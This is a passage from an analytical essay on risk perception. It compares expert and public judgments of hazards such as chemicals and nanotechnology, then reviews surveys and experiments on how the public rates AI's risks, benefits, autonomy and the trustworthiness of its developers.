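In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg says that experts' risk perception has the same structure and level as the public's, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate as drastically smaller than the public does.

CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes one of his studies, with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg, in which experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated nuclear hazards low but rated radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes, as high as the public did. If knowing about radiation were enough to calm people, the experts should have been calmer about radon too. However, radon kills many people, so the experts may have judged both risks correctly.

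Toxicologists provide a better test, because they can judge the same kind of evidence while working for different employers. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked members of the American Society of Toxicology whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Among those in industry, 22% agreed, compared with 48.9% in universities and 52.7% in government. This is affiliation bias, the tendency of experts who work for an industry to see its products as safer than other experts do.

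Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). Both times, they also asked the more general question of whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| Group | Animal reactions predict human reactions | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in humans |
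|---|---|---|
| Canada: industry | 68.2 | 42.1 |
| Canada: government | 68.4 | 56.4 |
| Canada: universities | 71.7 | 58.3 |
| Canada: general public | 60.3 | 82.3 |
| Britain: industry | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Britain: government | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Britain: universities | 36.9 | 39.3 |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general about as much as other toxicologists did, or more. But when a test had found cancer, their trust fell by 26 points in Canada and 22 in Britain. Trust among university toxicologists fell by 13 points in Canada and rose slightly in Britain, while trust among the Canadian public rose by 22 points.

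The pattern is more convincing than any single gap because it appears in three surveys. The Canadian groups contained only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point difference between industry and universities could be chance. Only about a third of the toxicologists in each country replied.

It is less clear that working for industry causes the difference. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products, which may have taught them that animal tests exaggerate the danger. Of all the British respondents, 85.5% thought some tests overestimate human risk because the animals receive very high doses. In Britain, women made up 38% of the university toxicologists but 23% of those in industry, and women gave higher risk ratings for 27 of the 29 hazards. People who already think chemicals are safe may also be more willing to work for a chemical company.

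The same surveys weaken the idea that experts judge risk from the data alone. The researchers showed the toxicologists a summary of four animal experiments on one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with an official American panel on all four. Among the Canadian toxicologists, women rated the evidence as stronger than men did, and those more worried about nuclear power rated it as stronger than those less worried.

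If AI resembles toxicology, surveys that sample mostly academics will understate how far company staff differ from the public.

### Nanotechnology and the certainty trough

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer parallel to AI than most of these cases, because researchers compared experts with the public while much about its risks was still unknown. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 nanotechnology applications and three other hazards. Both groups considered asbestos much riskier than the nanotechnology applications.

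Laypeople saw more risk overall than experts did, but in both groups the applications that seemed more dreadful also seemed riskier. Experts who had more confidence in government agencies saw less risk, and Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the experts trusted the agencies more than the public did. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect the experts' trust in regulators rather than their knowledge of nanoparticles.

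However, an American survey from the same year, of 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers, found that those with the most insight into the field had more concerns about health and the environment, TechNewsWorld reported. Dietram Scheufele, the survey's lead author, said the scientists were saying "we don't know" rather than reporting problems.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had described something similar in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are uncertain about it because they know how much judgment went into the tests. People who are committed to the technology but only use those results are much more certain, while outsiders who distrust the enterprise are also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because committed users are at the low point when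 uncertainty is graphed against distance from the research. He offered the graph as a sketch, not a measured curve.

In an AI company, the people in the trough would be executives, product managers and sales staff who are committed to a model but did not run its safety tests. They often decide whether to release the model and defend that decision in public, so a survey of researchers could miss the most confident people. The toxicology results fit this explanation, since university toxicologists spent more time on research than those in industry, but the results fit affiliation bias equally well. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people in the same company who work at different distances from the research.

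MacKenzie's argument concerns how certain people are about the technology. An engineer who knows a model's weaknesses well may know very little about the public, and the staff who answer complaints may know more.

### Errors or values

Whether a gap between insiders' and the public's judgments of risk reflects public ignorance depends partly on how risk is defined. Slovic came to argue that no neutral definition exists. In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999), he wrote that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and gave the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while deaths per employee rose slightly. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure is used, and data cannot determine that choice.

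Members of the public who give extra weight to catastrophe, consent or fairness may be applying values, which experts have no special authority to overrule. In the British survey, 63.5% of toxicologists agreed that risk is a subjective construct that mixes technical assumptions with personal and social values. Fischhoff adds in *Risk* that technical methods also contain values. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, usually adds up costs and benefits without considering who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

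The opposing view is that following public fears leads to more deaths. Stephen Breyer, then an American appeals judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, Congress and cautious regulators push one another into spending huge sums on tiny risks. His best-known example is a toxic waste site that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Sjöberg warns in *Rational Risk Perception* (2006) that conflicts over risk can distort how money is spent on reducing it, and that a society agreeing on high estimates of risk would pay heavily for them.

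Suppose a regulator can spend $10 million to save two lives from a hazard people dread, or 20 lives from one they don't. Defending the first choice on grounds of values means believing that each death from the dreaded hazard is at least ten times as bad as a death from the other. Some people might accept that for deaths a company imposes on its neighbours without asking, but probably not for every hazard that scores high on dread. A regulator cannot work out how much worse those deaths are from ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed, so a regulator who used those ratings and then counted the benefits separately would count some benefits twice.

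Some lay judgments are plainly wrong. In the American and Canadian surveys, the public tended to treat chemicals as either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between, and to regard even a small exposure as harmful. In Canada, 94% of toxicologists rejected the view that chemicals are either safe or dangerous. Better information about doses could change that belief, but it will not persuade someone who understands the dose and objects that nobody asked permission.

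A developer facing a hostile public needs to know which of these it is dealing with, and it can't tell from the size of the gap in ratings. Fischhoff suggests that experts might respect the public more if they could better predict its behaviour, even when they would prefer it to behave differently.

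## How the public rates AI on dread and unknown risk

A developer trying to predict how people will react to AI could start with how they rate it on dread and unknown risk. Some researchers take these ratings for granted. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by how they weigh AI's risks and benefits, starts from the premise that AI is a typical example of a new, hard-to-control hazard. The few studies that have asked people to rate AI on the original scales suggest that people find it unfamiliar, but not that they especially dread it.

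### Generative AI among other hazards

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the largest collection of such ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky these are, and another group of 2,360 rated them on nine characteristics much like the Oregon team's. The paper analyses the list as a whole and doesn't report AI's scores separately, but they are in the public dataset. The last ratings were collected in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show how people see the chatbots that came afterwards.

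The norms can still be used to check the map of dread and unknown risk. Two combinations of the nine scales account for almost 80% of the variation, much as in the Oregon studies, but the second accounts for barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to those exposed, which should define the unknown factor, were tied at least as closely to the first combination, which captures dread, as to the second. Unknown risk is a much less distinct factor with 1,004 hazards than with 30, so AI's score on it probably depends a lot on which other hazards are on the list.

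*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest placement of AI on dread and unknown risk, though it covers only seven hazards, all of them digital. It surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. The workers rated each hazard from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine characteristics, five for dread and four for unknown risk.

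| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored almost a point higher on unknown risk than any of the other six hazards. Carbone and colleagues placed it in the corner of the map where dread and unknown risk are both high, but its dread score was barely above the scale's midpoint of 4 and ranked fourth of the seven. It ranked second from last for overall risk.

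The comparison probably favours AI, because malware and identity theft are harmful by definition, while the questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or videos, with ChatGPT as an example. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* applies the psychometric method to tasks that AI might take on, and acknowledges that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

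Workers who dreaded generative AI more also rated it as riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards, while unknown risk had no relationship with perceived risk (−0.05). The Oregon team found that dread rarely explained why people disagree about the same hazard. AI may be an exception, perhaps because opinions of it vary so much. Its overall risk ratings had the widest spread of the seven, with a standard deviation of 1.55. If those ratings followed a bell curve, about one worker in six gave AI a 6 or a 7, although the average was below 4.

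These scores also suggest that people may consider AI fairly safe until something goes wrong. In the Oregon team's study of imaginary accidents, unknown risk predicted signal value better than dread did, and AI scores highest on unknown risk. A small AI incident could therefore alarm people much more than their ratings would lead a developer to expect. Carbone and colleagues did not ask about accidents, so this is a guess.

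### Which capabilities alarm people

A single score for AI hides large differences between capabilities. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years, such as "is humorous" or "determines warfare". Each person rated a random 15 on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Participants came from an online pool and resembled the German population in age, gender and education, but were not a probability sample.

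On average, people rated the 71 scenarios as risky (+34.7), close to neutral in benefit (−5.2) and negative overall (−19.7). Only 16 had a positive overall value. People rated misuse by criminals lowest overall (−66.1), followed by AI deciding about people's deaths (−51.4). They rated AI improving health highest (+23.8), followed by AI as a conversation partner in elderly care (+18.1).

Participants did not rate the scenarios for dread, control or any of the other characteristics, but many scenarios illustrate one of them and others offer a rough contrast. The matching of scenarios to characteristics below is an interpretation, and the numbers are Brauner and colleagues' risk ratings.

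| Characteristic | Scenario that illustrates it | Risk | Contrasting scenario | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Humans can no longer control AI | 57.2 | AI is always subordinate to us at work | 13.4 |
| Fatal or catastrophic | AI determines warfare | 66.4 | AI determines our leisure activities | 18.4 |
| Involuntary | AI supervises our private life | 67.1 | AI supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 |
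| Unfair | An elite influences AI | 45.1 | AI increases social justice | 28.3 |
| Unobservable | AI knows everything about me | 60.8 | AI explains its decisions | 11.3 |

**Control** has the most support. People rated the risk of AI that carries out medical diagnoses at 20.9 and the risk of AI that decides on treatments at 45.9. Their rating of overall value fell from +16.0 for diagnosis to −15.1 for treatment decisions. When asked to choose one priority for governing AI, 45.3% picked human control and supervision, and 13.0% picked transparency, the next most popular answer. Americans expressed similar views in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults. Even when asked about an AI tool proven better than a human at reading medical scans, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

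Ratings of **catastrophe** are less consistent. AI in warfare was among the three riskiest scenarios, but "destroys humanity" scored only 42.3, well below AI administering justice (64.6) or deciding who gets hired and fired (58.0). Low perceived likelihood doesn't explain this, because people thought AI judges even less likely than human extinction. The question was about personal risk, and people may find it easier to imagine losing a job to a machine's decision than dying with everybody else. Still, Roser reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That poll question named the threat directly and didn't ask people to compare it with anything.

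Involuntary exposure also seems to matter. Surveillance of private life scored 21 points higher for risk than surveillance of behaviour in public, where people are already used to being seen. In the American poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, which are all familiar nuisances that a company imposes on its neighbours.

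Unfairness has the smallest contrast in the table, although people also gave high risk ratings to AI that destroys many jobs (48.7) or decides who gets a loan (42.1).

Among the characteristics behind unknown risk, people seem to mind hidden knowledge more than newness. Two of the three scenarios rated safest were AI being funny (−22.5) and AI creating art that sells for money (−11.2), and both are new. AI becoming part of the human body is also new, but it scored 48.8 for risk. People rated delayed social harms as only moderately risky. For instance, AI that makes us need other people less scored 44.5 for risk, but its overall value (−48.6) was worse than that of AI judges (−43.3), apparently because people saw even less use for it.

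These contrasts are crude because a scenario that "increases social justice" describes a success, and AI in warfare differs from AI in leisure in many ways besides the number of possible deaths. Separating the characteristics requires experiments that vary one feature at a time.

### How risk and benefit combine

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how the average risk and benefit ratings of the 71 scenarios predict their overall value. Leaving out a small interaction term that was not statistically significant, the equation is roughly:

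value = 1.2 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit

Ten extra points of benefit raise a scenario's predicted value by about 7 points, and ten extra points of risk lower it by about 5. Self-driving cars, for example, scored 36.1 for risk and 22.3 for benefit, so their predicted value is 1.2 − 17.7 + 15.0, or −1.5. Their actual value was +3.6. (The article's abstract gives slightly different coefficients, −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit.) The perceived likelihood of a scenario was not significantly related to its value.

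The model accounts for 96.5% of the variation in average value ratings, not individual ones. The three ratings may also partly measure the same thing. Risk and benefit correlated at −0.52 across scenarios and −0.64 across people, which is consistent with the affect heuristic. The model is therefore better at describing which capabilities people dislike than at showing that more benefit would win them over.

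Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, seem to contradict the German results on medicine. They asked 399 British and American adults to rate 25 existing uses of AI from 1 to 5 for social risk and social value, and sorted the uses into six clusters. They report that respondents rated medical uses, such as assisted surgery and diagnosis, the riskiest (3.85), and chatbots for political propaganda both the most valuable (3.90) and the least risky (1.67). They suggest that people don't understand how such chatbots can mislead.

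A mix-up of labels is more likely. If each cluster's average counts in proportion to the number of uses in it, the 25 uses average 3.00 for value and 2.79 for risk. Another table in the same article gives almost exactly the reverse, 2.78 for value and 2.99 for risk. One of the tables has probably swapped the two scales, and the cluster table is the likelier culprit, because swapping them back makes sense of every cluster:

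| Cluster | Risk, as published | Value, as published | Risk, if swapped | Value, if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda chatbots | 1.67 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 1.67 |
| Targeted advertising, facial recognition, recruitment and similar | 2.27 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.27 |
| Voice assistants, self-driving cars, customer service and similar | 2.86 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| Surgery, diagnosis, drug combination | 3.85 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 3.85 |
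| Translation, speech-to-text, traffic management, airfare prediction | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.45 |
| Chess player | 2.16 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

The swapped version is consistent with the results of Brauner and colleagues, whose participants considered medical diagnosis the most useful of 71 scenarios. The published finding that people fear medical AI most is not safe to rely on.

### Does using AI calm people?

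If unfamiliarity made people uneasy about AI, their unease should fade with exposure, and Americans' exposure has grown. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier and more than double the share in 2023. Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, which may account for some of the increase. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half.

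Since 2021, Pew has also asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
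|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became famous, and has barely moved since. But since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so recent concern has grown fastest in an age group that uses AI heavily.

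More recently, Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise in expected harm may come from undecided people making up their minds.

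National trends do not show whether using AI calms the people who use it. Suppose 60% of non-users are concerned about AI, and using it lowers that share to 40%. If the share of users grows from 20% to 50%, overall concern should fall from 56% to 50%. But if bad news meanwhile raises concern by 10 percentage points in both groups, the overall figure rises to 60%, even though using AI still calms people. The American figures therefore show that any calming effect has been too weak to outweigh other influences.

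Comparing users with non-users would help only a little, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and many also cited worries about privacy and accuracy. Following the same people before and after they start using AI would be a better test.

The closest thing to such a comparison in these polls is Quinnipiac's breakdown by how much people say they know about AI:

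| Self-rated knowledge | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Very excited | Somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 7% | 37% |
| Just some | 35% | 48% | 4% | 33% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 39% | 3% | 9% |

People who say they know a lot about AI are both more excited and more likely to be very concerned than those who say they know hardly anything. The first group has only about 200 people, but the 19-point gap in strong concern is too large to attribute to chance. The German study provides weak evidence of the opposite pattern on risk. People who rated themselves as more able to understand and use AI saw slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −0.175, or about 3% of the variation) and somewhat more benefit (0.274).

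One way to reconcile these results is that using a chatbot teaches people about the chatbot but not about AI's effect on society, which is what worries them. Three in ten Americans told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 31% who expected a negative effect on themselves. Writing emails with ChatGPT doesn't show a person whether AI will put others out of work in 2040, so that part of the risk stays unknown.

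Worry about jobs may explain some of the trend. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and that the figure for adults under 30 rose from 61% to 73%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year, although only 30% of workers in 2026 were concerned about their own jobs. The pace of change may be another reason. About two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too fast, and people who get used to one model may not feel they know the next.

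### Trust in the people who build AI

Perhaps Americans object less to AI itself than to the people in charge of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten are not confident that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. If distrust explains the public's alarm, familiarity with the product wouldn't reduce it, because people learn very little about how a company behaves by using its chatbot.

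Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, tested something close to this using Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of a national probability panel. People rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit. Higher scores are always better, and AI scientists scored lowest overall.

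| Item | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Cutting corners | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Benefit me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

AI scientists' lowest score was for unintended consequences, which is part of the prudence measure. People rated them almost as careful as other scientists about not cutting corners, so the public seems to worry more about what the work will lead to than about sloppiness. The widest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was in trustworthiness.

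Walter and colleagues also checked whether the negativity was a passing reaction to something new. They found no significant overall improvement between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. One year is a short time to look for a change, though, and both surveys came after the jump in concern that Pew recorded. The belief that AI science "benefits me" rose more than any other, while perceived trustworthiness did not change, as one would expect if people were finding AI useful without coming to trust its makers.

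Trust overlaps with other explanations, though. Believing that scientists will cause unintended consequences is very close to believing that science does not fully understand the risk, which is one of the scales behind the unknown factor. The phrase "AI scientists" may also make some people think of professors and others of company engineers. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may distrust its makers as a result.

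Distrust may help explain why public opinion of AI is negative, but it doesn't explain why opinion has worsened since April 2025. Quinnipiac University found that 76% of Americans think businesses are not open enough about their use of AI, and that only 21% trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Both figures were largely unchanged from April 2025, while the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points.

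Party differences offer a rough check on whether distrust is the main source of concern about AI, because trust has shifted differently among Democrats and Republicans. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The parties also came to differ on AI companies, which 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans don't trust to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful difference. If distrust were the main source, concern should have split along the same lines. By June 2026, according to the Pew figures that Roser cites, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. That 7-point gap is about half the size of the gaps in trust, which is consistent with distrust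 being one of several causes of concern.

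## Experiments on the features of AI that alarm people

The German scenarios differ in too many ways to show which feature of a capability alarms people. Experiments can isolate one feature, usually by randomly giving people different versions of a vignette, a short description of an imaginary product or event.

To compare results from different scales, they report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow bell curves, a d of 0.3 means the average person in the more worried group is more worried than about 62% of the other group, and a d of 2 means more worried than about 98%.

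### Autonomy and high stakes

In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) separately varied how independently an AI system works and how serious its mistakes are, two features that usually come together. In late 2023 they surveyed 316 British people and 323 Arabs from the Gulf states. The low-stakes product was a cleaning robot and the high-stakes one a smart car, each in a version that needed human guidance and a version that worked by itself. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the product's risks concerned them and that it could bring positive changes.

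| Scenario | Risk, UK | Risk, Gulf | Benefit, UK | Benefit, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, human guidance | 2.60 | 3.42 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| Cleaning robot, independent | 2.63 | 3.35 | 4.66 | 4.85 |
| Smart car, human guidance | 4.44 | 4.06 | 3.68 | 4.47 |
| Smart car, independent | 5.16 | 4.26 | 3.20 | 4.44 |

Both groups found the independent cleaning robot about as risky as the one that needed guidance, and British participants found the independent one more useful. Independence raised the perceived risk of the car by 0.72 points in Britain (d of about 0.6) and 0.20 points in the Gulf (d of about 0.1). Switching from the robot to the car raised perceived risk much more, by 1.8 to 2.5 points in Britain (d of 1.4 to 2.0) and 0.6 to 0.9 points in the Gulf.

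The comparison of stakes is weaker evidence than the comparison of autonomy, because a car differs from a cleaning robot in cost, speed and sharing the road with strangers, as well as in the seriousness of its mistakes. The researchers also told participants beforehand that high "criticality" meant serious consequences from errors. According to the article, each person rated two of the four scenarios, but its statistics for the car scenarios include more than 300 people per country, so nearly everyone must have rated both versions of the car. People who see both versions can work out which difference they are supposed to notice.

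*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 American adults, recruited online, read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and changed only Corion's abilities between versions. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on, and had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze. Other versions explicitly described Corion as lacking these abilities.

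Participants then rated how harmful they thought AI was and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The table shows the effects as Cohen's d. For experiments 3 and 4, the figures are approximate conversions from the published test statistics, and "none" means no statistically significant effect.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: harm | Autonomy: bans | Sentience: harm | Sentience: bans |
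|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | none | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | none | none | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | none | none | none |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, but the effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment. The descriptions made the difference in autonomy clear. In the first experiment, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, against 12 for the other version. However, the questions about harm concerned robots and AIs in general. Reading about one imaginary assistant may do little to change a person's opinion of a whole technology, so Corion itself may have worried people more than the small effects suggest.

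Autonomy also did not increase support for bans, even though people who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support them (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). Developers can't assume that a feature that makes people uneasy will also make them demand restrictions.

*Suspicious of AI?*, by Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, also concluded that perceived autonomy affects how threatening people find AI. The clearest evidence on human supervision, the opposite of autonomy, comes from medicine. In an experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, patients were 17.9 percentage points more likely to accept an AI device if they learned that a health professional would oversee it. High rather than low accuracy raised acceptance by 14.9 points and regulatory approval by 13.3, while the protocol for managing safety made no significant difference.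 Patients therefore cared about supervision at least as much as accuracy. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian experiment on AI in facial surgery, similarly summarises earlier research as showing that patients are comfortable with AI if a doctor supervises the final decision.

### Human-likeness and human jobs

Describing Corion as having feelings had no consistent effect on alarm. It raised perceived harm and support for bans in the second experiment, lowered support for bans in the third, and had no effect on either in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest two explanations for the change: ChatGPT had become famous by the third experiment, and the later descriptions separated feelings from autonomy, which people may otherwise assume go together. Describing feelings more reliably led people to think that AIs deserve moral consideration, such as respectful treatment.

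People may object more to AI taking a human's place than to AI resembling a human. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matching each country's population by age and gender. They did not run an experiment on the jobs themselves, since everyone answered about all six: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Participants completed three tasks, all on scales from 0 to 100:

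1. They rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be.
2. After a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each of these traits.
3. They rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

The researchers then counted how many of a job's eight requirements each person thought AI could meet. If someone thinks a judge's fairness should be 90 and AI could reach 70, AI fails that requirement. If it also fails on warmth, sincerity, tolerance and imagination but passes on the other three, the score is 3 out of 8. A shortfall of one point counts as much as a shortfall of 50.

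Fear was about one point lower for each extra requirement met, but the score explained only 0.4% of the variation among individuals. When fear was averaged for each job in each country, the score explained 40%. Sjöberg criticised the psychometric studies for the same gap between averages and individuals. The theory may help to predict which jobs a country will want to keep for humans, but it is almost no help in predicting which people will object.

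The 40% figure needs some care, because what people demanded of a job explained 28.5% of the variation in average fear by itself, while what they thought AI could become explained almost none. The score's share fell to about 15% when the researchers accounted for some jobs being more frightening than others everywhere. Dong and colleagues also did not measure worries about unemployment or privacy, so they can't say how much the mismatch matters apart from those worries.

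AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and considerably more feared than the theory predicts. One possible reason is that a defendant can't choose another judge or walk away, while the listed traits describe only the judge. Average fear across the six jobs was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In the last three countries, fear didn't follow the mismatch.

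Dong and colleagues also asked people to guess how afraid most others in their country were. The guesses correlated with people's own fear, from 0.49 in South Africa to 0.74 in China, and most people guessed too high. Offering a random half of participants in Britain and South Korea a reward for accuracy didn't improve their guesses. The survey did not sample developers, but if they also start from their own feelings and are calmer than the public, they could easily guess too low.

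### Consent and who benefits

Among the features that concern personal data, consent has the most direct experimental support. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each, in which someone shared their conversations with a third party. The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the data, where, for what purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had consented, whether the data was anonymous, and whether it still contained identifying information.

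Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information affected how appropriate people found the sharing. The other four details had no detectable effect, including whether the recipient was a hospital, a charity or a big technology company, and whether the purpose was to assess mental health or to personalise advertising.

This experiment comes closest of any here to testing whether people mind who profits, and it suggests that they care more about permission. The test is limited because all the participants already used a commercial chatbot, and "a big tech company" may sound less greedy than a named firm run by a billionaire. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may regard any sharing of their chats as wrong, whoever receives them. Permission also mattered in the medical experiment, where patients were 10.9 percentage points more likely to accept a device if it used their data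 only after they opted in.

Misuse of data can also feel like a personal wrong. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment on AI personalisation, measured how betrayed participants felt. Their ratings were 1.06 points higher when data about people's preferences was involved and 0.90 points higher when sensitive data was. Ordinary shopping preferences therefore provoked at least as strong a reaction as data that people usually guard. Participants who had chosen to use the AI felt less betrayed, perhaps because people who expect betrayal avoid it.

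### Catastrophe and everyday harms

Catastrophic potential is central to dread, so stories about AI destroying humanity might dominate people's fears. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effects of such stories in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 American and British participants in total. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the same newspaper style, so that the items would differ only in content.

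The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and they slightly increased it in the first experiment.

In every group, people considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but thought the impact of the two would be about the same. The similar impact ratings are hard to take literally, because participants used a scale from 1 to 10, which left no room to rate the end of humanity as thousands of times worse than job losses.

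These experiments varied the news about AI, not what an AI system could do. They show that coverage can modestly shift beliefs about catastrophe, at least just after people read it, but they can't show how people would react to a product that could actually cause a catastrophe.

### Uses that Americans reject

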